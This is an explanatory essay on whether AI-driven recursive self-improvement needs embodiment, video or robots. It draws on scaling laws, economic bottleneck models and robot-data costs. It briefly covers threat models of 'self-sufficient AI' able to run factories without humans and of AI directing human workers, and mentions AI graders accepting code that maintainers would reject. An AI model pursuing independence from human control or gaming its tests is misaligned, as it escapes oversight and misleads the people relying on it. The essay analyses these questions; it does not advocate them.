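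Dupoux and his co-authors point out that no animal starts life with a randomly wired brain, so some of children's advantage in learning may come from evolution rather than from what they see. The comparison also shows that children are better learners, but an AI company can still train a worse learner on far more text.

### People blind from birth

Science does not depend on visual data, since people blind from birth or infancy have done it. Hoby Wedler, who was born blind, earned a doctorate in chemistry at the University of California, Davis. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one and in 1711 became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge, the post Isaac Newton had held.

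LeCun has considered the objection that blind children learn without sight. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes him as saying that "for blind children, it's touch". He can then still claim that people learn from the physical world, but not that they need to see it. A blind child learns the shape of a cup by turning it over and the layout of a room by walking around it, sensing only a small part of either at a time. If that is enough, a learner who can choose what to examine next may need far less data than a sighted child receives.

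These examples are therefore a strong objection to the idea that AI must master video before it can do research, but a much weaker one to the idea that it needs a body, because Wedler and Saunderson grew up with bodies. Every human scientist has had a body, so human examples can't show whether a body is necessary.

### From grounding to research

The whole argument for the grounding reading has three premises and a conclusion:

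1. Original research requires causal understanding and planning.
2. A system can acquire these only by acting in the world or watching it.
3. Language-trained systems have done neither.
4. So language-trained systems can't do original research, and the self-sustaining loop can't start until AI has learned from the world.

Few people would reject the first premise outright, but if Clark is right that most progress comes from scaling up systems and fixing what breaks, AI research may not need much originality. Fixing what breaks still requires finding the cause, so a less demanding version of the premise would remain.

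Ma and Narayanan accept a version of the second premise but deny that the world has to be physical. By *embodiment* they mean being present in physical space, whereas grounding only has to link symbols to something outside them. They then break intelligence down into four abilities and ask what each one needs:

- Prediction needs neither grounding nor a body. Language models predict text very well from its statistics alone.
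- Motivation needs grounding, because something outside the symbols has to make one outcome better than another.
- Understanding causes needs interaction. The system has to act, observe what changes and act again, in an environment with consistent rules.
- Learning from experience needs feedback on which outcomes were good. Programs that taught themselves chess and Go got this without a body.

Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence requires grounding, but that a digital environment can provide it. As an example, they imagine a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money on the internet. It writes and sells software, keeps notes, sees what pays and does more of it, and a person carries out its instructions when a website blocks bots. The example doesn't prove much, since they assume that someone has implemented the agent optimally. Their argument also depends on their choice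 of four abilities, and they acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions.

They also concede that learning physical intuition without a body may be so inefficient that embodiment is the only practical way to do it. And they expect artificial intelligence to arise from embodiment *first*, because a digital environment as rich and consistent as reality is so hard to build. This second concession comes close to accepting the grounding reading's order of events. But it matters less for AI research than for intelligence in general, because code and training runs are already digital and don't need to be simulated.

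Other philosophers think text can supply some grounding. Ma and Narayanan cite Mollo and Millière, who argue that a language model's internal states can refer to things beyond language, and contrast them with Bender and Koller, who argue that no amount of text can provide meaning. If Mollo and Millière are right, a model can get some causal understanding from the writing of people who have acted in the world and observed it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) mentions evidence that a language model trained on moves in the board game Othello forms a representation of the game, but warns that predicting plausible sequences doesn't guarantee an accurate understanding of what an action would do.

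The third premise has become harder to defend now that language models run code. A model that changes a line, runs the program and gets a different error is acting on something and observing the result. The third premise is therefore false if "the world" includes computers. It is closer to true if the phrase means only the physical world, but then anyone defending the second premise has to explain why pressing a light switch teaches cause and effect and changing a line of code doesn't.

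Researchers have already begun building world models of experiments. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads records of past experiments and predicts how well new proposals will work. The system then runs a few of the most promising proposals and adds the results to the records. This applies LeCun's loop of imagining, predicting and checking to training runs, without using video.

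A defender of the grounding reading could reply that a system learns only about code from working with code. People develop a general sense of causes over years of dropping, pushing and breaking things, and bringing it to new problems might be what lets them ask questions nobody has asked before. This reply could be correct, and it would explain why AI could become good at engineering while remaining poor at choosing problems, roughly the pattern Lambert expects for other reasons. But it is a hypothesis about how knowledge transfers, and the fact that human researchers acquired their judgement this way doesn't show that a machine must.

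Dupoux and his co-authors offer another reason to think that current systems are incomplete. An AI model stops learning once it is in use, and human experts have to collect new data, choose a training recipe and build a new version. They propose a controller that would do this automatically while the system operates in the real world. Depending on human experts is a serious limitation for an ordinary robot. But much of the experts' work is AI research, which is what RSI would automate. If an AI agent could collect the data and run the training, human experts would no longer be needed for this work, even though each model still stopped learning on release.

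### When AGI includes robotics by definition

Another argument for the conclusion makes no claim about how minds learn. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who builds coding agents, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that an AI able to do everything people can do would have to do physical work, which he describes as the largest part of the economy. He complains that people in the San Francisco Bay Area leave physical tasks out of their definition of AGI. He thinks AI won't do much physical work. Robot learning follows scaling laws similar to those for language, he says, but the data is too expensive to collect. Factories already have specialised machines, and many of the remaining tasks aren't worth automating, such as unloading his dishwasher, which takes him two minutes.

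Dettmers has a point about the definition of AGI. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's observation that common definitions dropped the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling with objects. Current definitions differ on whether physical tasks count. Goldfeder and colleagues quote one from Hassabis that covers "pretty much any cognitive task", and note that it seems to exclude locomotion. But the definition SmarterX attributes to him includes robotics. Steve Wozniak's test is whether a machine can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

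If Dettmers is right that "AGI" includes robotics, someone could repeat Sexton's inference with a definition in place of a claim about bodies: RSI needs AGI, AGI includes robotics, and so RSI needs robotics. The inference is valid, but its first premise is much less plausible than it sounds. People usually have good reason to believe that AGI would be enough for RSI, because a system that could do everything people do could also do AI research. It doesn't follow that RSI needs AGI. Similarly, anyone who can complete a triathlon can both swim and ride a bicycle, but people can ride bicycles without being able to swim.

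The first premise seems more plausible if "AGI" means a system that can do all the cognitive work of an AI researcher. But then the second premise is false, because that work doesn't include making coffee. No single definition of AGI makes both premises plausible. Redefining AGI can change the date on which it arrives without changing what a training run requires.

Dettmers doesn't make this inference. His case against runaway self-improvement is that linear progress needs exponentially growing resources, whether humans or AI do the work. He believes chips have almost stopped improving in any way that matters and that the transformer, the standard design for language models, is close to physically optimal. If he is right, a superintelligence would fill gaps in what AI can do without advancing the state of the art much further. The same argument would apply to an AI with excellent robots.

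Eth and Davidson model a software-only loop that accelerates if $r$ is above 1, and they think it probably is. In their terms, Dettmers is claiming that $r$ is or soon will be well below 1. He could be right if the easy improvements have run out, but he supports this mainly with examples from hardware and physics, and their loop doesn't depend on better chips.

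## The case that the loop starts in software but needs the physical world to continue

Some people agree that AI research happens on computers but expect automated research to run short of something computers can't supply, such as chips, knowledge that only experts have, or people to build power stations. This middle position follows the supply reading. Its supporters disagree about what will run out first, and only some of the possible shortages involve robots.

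### Erdil's doubts about a software-only loop

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he gave a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, and a 30% chance of it happening within 10. He based this partly on extrapolating the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia until it matched the world's pay for remote work, which he put at roughly $20 trillion a year. That would take seven or eight years at past growth rates, but he expected growth to slow. Growth had not slowed by mid-2026, when Nvidia's quarterly revenue was up 106% from a year earlier (Fortune, *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*).

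Erdil doesn't expect a software-only loop, which would make his forecast much too slow. He thinks a researcher's job is messier than writing code and interpreting results, and so not much easier to automate than other remote work. The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a similar point in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. Erdil adds that researchers need real-world data and compute for experiments, and would have to wait for both even with a vast increase in thinking. He also thinks software progress may depend on a growing stock of chips, because some algorithmic advances show their benefits only at large scale.

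Erdil calls these arguments "not very strong". He still gives a roughly 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithms will improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubles. If his arguments fail, he considers a software-only explosion about as likely as not.

He instead expects that AI will first do much of the economy's work, and that the proceeds will pay for the chips and data that faster research needs. His co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *AGI is still 30 years away*, that talking about an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance.

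None of these doubts is specifically about robots. If an experiment is delayed by a lack of chips, AI that can do household chores won't shorten the delay.

### What Moravec's paradox predicts

Erdil also relies on Moravec's paradox, which LeCun uses to argue that current AI is missing something. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility (quoted in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*).

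Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had much longer to improve the older skills. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, adds that a skill has to matter for survival. Seeing and grasping are ancient and useful, whereas proving theorems is recent and probably had little effect on how many children people had. One sign of a highly evolved skill is that people vary little in it. In a recorded conversation, Erdil and Barnett, then colleagues at Epoch AI, contrast chess, where people vary widely, with handling objects, where they vary little. Computers needed about 100,000 times more computing power, counting software improvements as extra computing power, to get from club player to world champion, whereas most people can assemble flat-pack furniture.

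For this reason, Erdil listed the abstract parts of AI research among the tasks AI would automate early, and the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons among those it would automate late. So the paradox is a reason to expect that capable robots will take a long time, and that automated AI research will come before them.

By 2025 Erdil was using the paradox to make a different point, that AI's speed advantage is smaller on tasks that evolution has better prepared people to do. By his estimates, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at the online research that OpenAI's Deep Research does. He therefore expects that automating all remote work will at first take at least as much computation as the brains of the people who do it now.

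That would require an enormous number of chips. Erdil estimates that at the end of 2024 all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could together perform about $4 \times 10^{21}$ operations a second, and that one brain performs about $10^{15}$. On these figures, the chips were equivalent to about four million brains. That is a tiny share of the world's workforce, but far more than the number of people at the leading AI companies. A shortage of chips could therefore delay the automation of all remote work by decades without delaying the automation of AI research.

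The Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) summarises the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's view that the paradox reflects technologists' values more than facts. If he is right, the paradox is weak evidence both that robots will come late and that automated research will come early.

### How much a slow remainder costs

Suppose AI does a share $f$ of a project's work $s$ times faster, and the rest continues at its old pace. The project then takes $(1-f)+f/s$ of its original time, so by Amdahl's law the overall speed-up is

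$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI 1,000 times faster | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |

If AI speeds up 80% of the work, making that part a thousand times faster instead of ten adds very little. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a hundredfold speed-up in coding would make algorithms improve about five times faster, which is roughly what the formula gives for 80%.

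Sight or physical work could hold up AI research only if it already took a noticeable share of the time and other work had to wait for it. Even if it took 1% of the time, speeding up everything else could make the whole process up to 100 times faster. Most repairs in a data centre don't require other work to wait.

For robotics to be necessary, people would also have to be unable to speed up the physical work themselves. If physical work takes up 5% of a project's time and AI does the rest 100 times faster, the project goes about 17 times faster. If the company also hires ten times as many technicians, and the work divides evenly among them, the project goes about 69 times faster without any robots.

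Finally, there would have to be no bigger delay elsewhere. If waiting for experiments takes 20% of a project's time, physical work takes 1%, and AI does the rest instantly, the project goes 4.8 times faster. Perfect robots that did the physical work instantly would only raise that to 5 times. They would help much more if the wait for experiments had already been eliminated.

### Whether clever researchers can make up for scarce chips

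The formula treats each kind of work as fixed, but a team that is short of one thing can often use more of another. Economists call two inputs *substitutes* if plenty of one largely makes up for a shortage of the other, as with butter and margarine, and *complements* if it doesn't, as with bicycle frames and wheels. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements, and at 0 the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions.

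Thinking and compute could be either. A better researcher might choose experiments more carefully, or learn from a small one what others would need a large one to find out. But if an idea has to run at nearly full size before anyone can trust it, more thinking won't replace the chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula in which research compute $K$ and labour $L$ combine to produce research effort:

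$$F=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. If both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, and AI multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays fixed, effort rises about 30-fold when $\sigma$ is 2. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, effort doesn't quite double, and no amount of extra labour would raise it above 2.

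A software-only loop therefore depends heavily on $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the loop can explode, provided ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. Whitfill and Wu show that if $\sigma$ is below 1, an explosion would require past discoveries to make new ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion anyway, which they find fairly implausible.

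To estimate $\sigma$, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. Their baseline specification uses the amount of research compute as the input. The alternative uses the number of experiments near the size of the leading models that this compute could run, because each such experiment needs more compute as models grow.

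| Data used | $\sigma$, research compute | $\sigma$, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

In the main estimates, research compute and labour look like strong substitutes, but near-frontier experiments and labour look like almost perfect complements. The second estimate of the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from 0. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but the baseline figure of 0.89 is below 1, which implies complements, though only by about one standard error.

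The dataset is also small, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. They warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, so for now either answer is possible.

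### When some tasks stay with people

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides research into tasks. AI can do a share $\alpha$ of them, only people can do the rest, and the tasks are complements. With unlimited AI labour, research capacity would reach at most

$$(1-\alpha)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

times what the same people could manage alone, where $\sigma$ now measures substitution between tasks. If $\sigma$ is 0, the limits for 80%, 95% and 99% are 5, 20 and 100, exactly as in the bottleneck formula. At Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61, they are about 62, 2,200 and 130,000. The bottleneck formula can therefore make a small slow remainder look much more serious than it is.

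Still, if AI takes on no new tasks, the tasks it can't do eventually limit the pace of progress, however efficient it becomes at the rest. Economists call this a Baumol effect. If AI instead takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. Tadepalli finds that the loop accelerates by itself only if both kinds of progress are fast enough. It can do so even if people keep some tasks forever, provided their share of the work keeps shrinking quickly.

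Tadepalli calculates a rate of return for each kind of progress, and both returns have to be above 1 for the acceleration to last. The central estimates are 3.45 for taking on new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns are above 1 in 49% of simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence, although Tadepalli cautions that this isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the only obstacle in 37% of the simulations, and the tasks AI can't do are the only obstacle in 7%. Naam is more pessimistic in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

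Neither economics paper measures embodiment directly. Whitfill and Wu study staff and chips. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, the lengths of the software and research tasks that models can complete, to estimate how quickly AI takes on new tasks. This measure would count a five-minute cable replacement as automated because it is short, even if no robot could do it.

Under this model, if 1% of research were physical work that always needed people, the human share could never fall below 1%, and the acceleration would eventually end. But the limit on research capacity would be between 100 and 130,000 times what people could do alone, for values of $\sigma$ from 0 to 0.61. Tadepalli also leaves out the compute that experiments need, which could stop the acceleration much earlier.

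### Knowledge that nobody has recorded

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks data is the scarce input. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he argues that AI research depends on many skills that people learn through experience, from designing experiments to running huge computing clusters and producing chips. Much of what they learn has never been written down. Better sample efficiency would let AI learn more from each example, but it would still need examples to learn from.

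Reed imagines every employee at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, narrating the job and answering the AI's questions. He suspects that an AI company would need months of recordings to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that delays like these could add up to several years. This is one of the few cases where better learning from video would clearly help, since a model that could learn a job by watching would need less narration. But the recordings would teach the model to make chips, which a software-only loop doesn't require.

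Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report on software-only loops, expects sample efficiency to improve quickly once AI does the research, because people already learn from far less data than AI does. He thinks an algorithm that learned new digital skills as easily as people do might need only a little data from the physical world. He also expects companies to pay for whatever data they lack. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says money may not be enough because there are only so many top experts to hire.

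In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) allows that AI may automate AI research but doubts that other abilities would quickly follow, because AI gets good at what it can practise. For most jobs, the internet contains plenty of advice but no record of anyone doing the work. Learning from that advice is like learning chess from the commentary without seeing the games. For some jobs the data don't exist anywhere yet, because nobody knows how customers or voters will react until they have something to react to.

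The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects AI that improves itself in an isolated data centre to get better at its own tests and not much else. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code submissions that AI graders accept on the SWE-Bench benchmark.

Reed's main exception is coding, because the text of a program is the work itself and AI companies are their own customers for it. This matters because the loop starts with code. His argument gives little reason to doubt that AI can keep improving its training software, but more reason to doubt that it would learn to run a company along the way. As a remedy, he proposes putting AI to work throughout the economy, where it would get most of what it is missing from customers and colleagues. He mentions robotics only as a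 later way to reach problems that text can't capture.

### From software to chips and factories

In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, sets a stricter condition. He says a system can't recursively self-improve unless it can also improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. He was answering a question about experiments such as A-Evolve-Training, in which an AI system tried out training methods over four rounds and modestly raised a language model's benchmark scores.

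Bentley's condition seems too strict as a definition. An AI that finds a way to train its successor with half the compute has improved it, and the successor may find another saving on the same chips. The condition is more convincing as a prediction about how far this process can go, since savings on a fixed stock of chips must eventually run out. Real-world tests need a physical setting such as a kitchen only if the product is a robot that will work there.

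Forethought separates the kinds of improvement that Bentley combines. Eth and Davidson modelled its *software loop*. In the *chip-technology loop*, AI also designs better chips and better ways to make them. In the *full industrial loop*, AI also does the manufacturing, so more AI leads to more factories, more chips and then more AI.

The physical world matters more at each stage. AI can design a chip on a computer, but somebody has to try out a new manufacturing process in a factory. Expanding the whole industry involves mining, construction and repairs, so this is where robots would be most useful. Even then, robots are necessary only if there aren't enough people to do the work or if people cost too much.

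The loops also run at different speeds. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) defines a loop's *generation time* as the time it takes to go round the loop once. If improving the software takes three months and producing a new generation of chips takes two years, the software improves eight times for every generation of chips.

Ord describes a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. They take two years to double the chips' speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. A real factory can't keep halving the time it takes to produce a new chip. Ord proves that if the time between chip generations can't fall below some minimum, capabilities can't become infinite by any particular date, however large the improvements.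 Capabilities could still grow faster than exponentially, even with slow factories.

### AI that could survive without people

The most demanding version of the full industrial loop is what Ajeya Cotra of METR calls *self-sufficient AI*. Such an AI could run its power plants, repair its machines, mine raw materials and make enough chips to keep growing even if everyone died. By definition, this takes robots or some substitute for them. Recursive self-improvement requires much less, because people can do the physical work as long as they are around.

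In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Cotra suspects that their main weakness is the AI that controls them, which could improve quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just the right force, and a human body can work for decades. A robot that goes back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out would be a poor replacement for a person. Lee also remembers seeing delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere. Six years later, the company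 behind them is far bigger, but the robots still aren't everywhere.

The number of robots matters too. Cotra suggests companies may be making about 10,000 humanoids a year. If production doubled annually, it would reach about 10 million a year after a decade. That might be enough for Cotra, who thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. Lee has in mind 100 million to a billion robots, and expects reaching that number to take 10 to 20 years after the first prototype that can do everything a human body can.

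Lee also raises the problem of tacit knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of that knowledge by then, because doing so is profitable, and that AI may be good enough at trial and error to work out the rest. She also thinks a superintelligent AI might bypass robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

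Lee and Cotra both expect a weaker milestone to come earlier, in which AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. Cotra thinks a few thousand people could plausibly be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because someone has to be on site wherever a machine breaks, such as at a mine in Chile. He also hopes people wouldn't tolerate this arrangement.

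## What it costs to scale video and robotics

People who expect robotics and video to hold AI back for decades usually point to the cost. Video is expensive because it takes so much computation to process, although there is plenty of it to download. Robot data has so far needed much less computation, but almost all of it has to be created first.

### From seconds of video to tokens

A multimodal model has to turn video into tokens before it can process it. Google's developer guide for its Gemini models, *Video understanding*, gives the rates. By default, Gemini takes one frame from each second of video and turns it into 66 tokens. Sound adds 32 tokens a second, and timestamps bring the total to about 100. At high resolution, each frame takes 258 tokens, for a total of about 300 a second.

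Someone speaking at 150 words a minute produces roughly 12,000 tokens of text in an hour. An hour of video at the default rate is 360,000 tokens, or 30 times as many. If the video is a lecture and the speaker's words carry most of the content, processing the video instead of a transcript takes much more computation and adds little information.

At one frame a second, the model may also miss details when things move quickly, as Google warns. If someone takes five seconds to tie a knot, the model gets five still pictures, which may not show which end went under the other. Developers can raise the frame rate, but the number of tokens rises with it. At 30 frames a second and high resolution, video would take about 7,800 tokens a second.

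Newer Gemini models can also search a long video for the relevant parts, which uses up to 88% fewer tokens. Using video then takes less compute, but the method helps less with training because the model must already be able to tell which parts matter.

### A million hours of video beside a language model

A common rule of thumb for training compute is

$$C = 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when training corrects it.

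Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on a million hours of video, which is 3.6 billion seconds. At 100 tokens a second, $D$ is 360 billion, so

$$C = 6 \times 10^{11} \times 3.6 \times 10^{11} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train Grok 4, a language model released in July 2025. The video run would take less than 1/2,000 as much compute.

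| Tokens per second | Tokens in a million hours | Training compute | Share of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (one frame, low resolution) | 0.36 trillion | $2.2 \times 10^{23}$ | 0.04% |
| 300 (one frame, high resolution) | 1.1 trillion | $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ | 0.13% |
| 7,800 (30 frames, high resolution) | 28 trillion | $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ | 3.4% |

A leading AI company can afford a million hours of video, even with every frame at high resolution. That much video comes to nearly as many tokens as the 30 trillion tokens of text in LeCun's comparison between a language model and a child.

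But a million hours is only about a thousandth of the internet's video, which Li puts at roughly a billion hours in *Robotics has a scaling law*. Training the same model on all of it would take a little under half of Grok 4's compute at 100 tokens per second of video, 1.3 times Grok 4's compute at 300, and 34 times with every frame. So whether video costs too much depends mainly on how much detail a model needs. One company could train on all of the internet's video for about the price of a frontier language model if one frame a second is enough, but it would have to leave out most of the footage if the model needs every frame, though much of that footage is repetitive anyway.

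The formula gives only a rough idea of the cost. It leaves out storing and decoding the footage, and the extra work of relating distant moments in a long video. Google's rates are also for models that answer questions about video, and a model that generates every frame could need far more tokens. A JEPA model, which predicts a more abstract description, might need fewer.

Developers have so far used much less compute to train video and world models than language models. According to Li, Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of web video. Epoch AI estimates that the version for controlling robots took $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, about a twenty-thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Nvidia's largest Cosmos world model took an estimated $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or 0.6% of Grok 4's. These figures show that companies can afford to train larger video models, but a larger model might not work,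 because nobody has yet found a method for video as reliable as next-token prediction is for text.

### Why robot data is scarce

Language models began with a huge stock of text that people had written for other reasons. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text, and notes that robotics has no equivalent. One paragraph of text can provide many training examples, because the model can predict what comes next at different points. A training example for a robot usually needs camera images and a record of how the robot's joints moved next, a record that ordinary video lacks.

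The traditional way to get both is *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot through a task. For example, an operator might use controls to make two robot arms pour water from a pitcher into a glass while a computer records the images, joint positions and movements. In training, the model predicts the movements from the images and joint positions, and the training program corrects it when its predictions differ from the operator's movements.

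The largest robotics datasets in 2023 held a few tens of hours, the roboticist Karl Pertsch told Davison in *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. Twenty-one institutions then pooled their recordings from 22 kinds of robot to make Open X-Embodiment, which holds about 2,000 hours. Most of it came from laboratories, so a follow-up project, DROID, sent 50 people to record in more realistic places, including graduate students' homes. Scale AI, which sells training data, says it has since collected more than 100,000 hours in a year. Li cites an estimate by the investment firm Bessemer that about 300,000 usable hours exist worldwide.

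Companies seldom publish the price of an hour of teleoperation. The robotics company Generalist calls large teleoperation datasets "expensive and difficult to scale" without giving a figure. Each hour requires at least an hour of an operator's wages, the use of a robot, and time to reset everything between attempts. If an hour cost $50, a figure assumed only for illustration, a million hours would cost $50 million and a billion hours $50 billion. A large AI company could easily pay the first sum, but the second would be a major investment for anyone. An hour of teleoperation also contains less than an hour's worth of normal work because, as Generalist notes, operators can't feel what the robot is touching, have trouble seeing, and have to cope with a delay.

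A real robot can't practise faster than real time because physical processes such as water pouring can't be sped up. Its motors can often move faster, but friction then behaves differently and the camera images blur, so the robot would be practising a somewhat different task. In any case, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) found that today's robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people.

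The only way to collect real robot experience more quickly is to use more robots. A robot that runs for 20 hours a day produces 7,300 hours of data a year. Collecting a million hours would take 137 robots one year, and a billion hours would take 137,000 robots one year, all with operators working in shifts. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) says that teleoperation on this scale would take decades. That is true for a laboratory with five robots, which would need 27 years to reach a million hours, but not for a company with several hundred.

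### What the scaling laws measure

More data is worth its cost only if it makes robots better. A *scaling law* is a formula that relates a model's performance to the amount of data, the size of the model or the training compute. *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) measured scaling laws for robotics by combining results from earlier papers. That was before late 2025, when Generalist says its GEN-0 model showed for the first time that robotics has scaling laws. The change since the 2024 paper is in the amount of data.

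In one of the clearest experiments, researchers at Nvidia and two universities trained a vision-language-action model on video from cameras that people wore on their heads (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *EgoScale*). Software estimated people's wrist and finger movements and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand. The researchers trained separate versions on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of video, then gave each version a small number of teleoperated demonstrations, usually 100 per task, and tested it on a real robot. The tasks included rolling up a T-shirt, separating one card from a deck, and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe.

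The model's error in predicting human movements fell in an almost perfectly straight line against the logarithm of the hours of data. The robot's performance also rose with each increase in data, which matters because a model can get better at prediction without becoming more useful on a real robot.

A straight line on a logarithmic scale is good news for reliability but bad news for cost, since each equal improvement takes ten times as much data as the last. *IronMind* (2026) reports the same shape from 250 to 10,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) expresses it as a formula for the success rate after $H$ hours of human video:

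$$SR = a + b \log_{10} H$$

On a simulated benchmark with familiar scenes, success rose from 71.2% at 100 hours to 80.0% at 10,000, or about 4.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in data. If that continued, 95% success would take about 26 million hours. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, and the gains were larger in unfamiliar scenes, but the estimate shows how quickly the demand for data could grow.

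Those experiments used human video. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), success on 25 tasks rose as real-world training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, and the trend was similar on three types of robot.

More data doesn't always help, though. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) compares three ways of labelling human video with actions. One estimates hand movements. The other two use *latent actions*, in which a model infers what changed between frames and uses that change in place of the missing action. Each success rate below comes from 60 trials on a real robot.

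| Labelling method | No human video | 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand movements | 55% | 58% | 75% | 55% |
| Latent actions (DreamDojo) | 55% | 62% | 75% | 77% |
| Latent actions (LAPT-Scale) | 55% | 63% | 80% | 85% |

With hand-movement labels, 5,000 hours of video did no better than none. The drop from 75% to 55% is probably too large to be due to chance. The difference between the two latent-action methods at 5,000 hours could well be due to chance, so the table is good evidence that labelling matters but weaker evidence that LAPT-Scale's version is the best.

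A company also cannot make up for a shortage of recordings by training on the same ones repeatedly. *Mind to Hand* (2025) finds that robot training fits a scaling law, first developed for language models, in which data becomes less useful each time the model trains on it.

Larger models don't make up for a shortage of data. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), researchers at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi trained a model on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of a set of about 20,000 hours. With the two smaller amounts, the model began to memorise its training data, and its error on new examples went back up. Varying the model's size from about 2 billion to 10 billion parameters made less difference than varying the amount of data, and the researchers concluded that data was the main bottleneck.

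Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* has a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The company found that models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while models with 7 billion kept going. This is compatible with Xiaomi's result if a model has to reach a certain size before extra data does much good. Generalist also reports a power law,

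$$L(D) = (D_c/D)^{\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the prediction error, $D$ is now the number of recorded movements, and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants that depend on the task. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the error by about a fifth. These are a company's results on its own data, and it sells access to the model.

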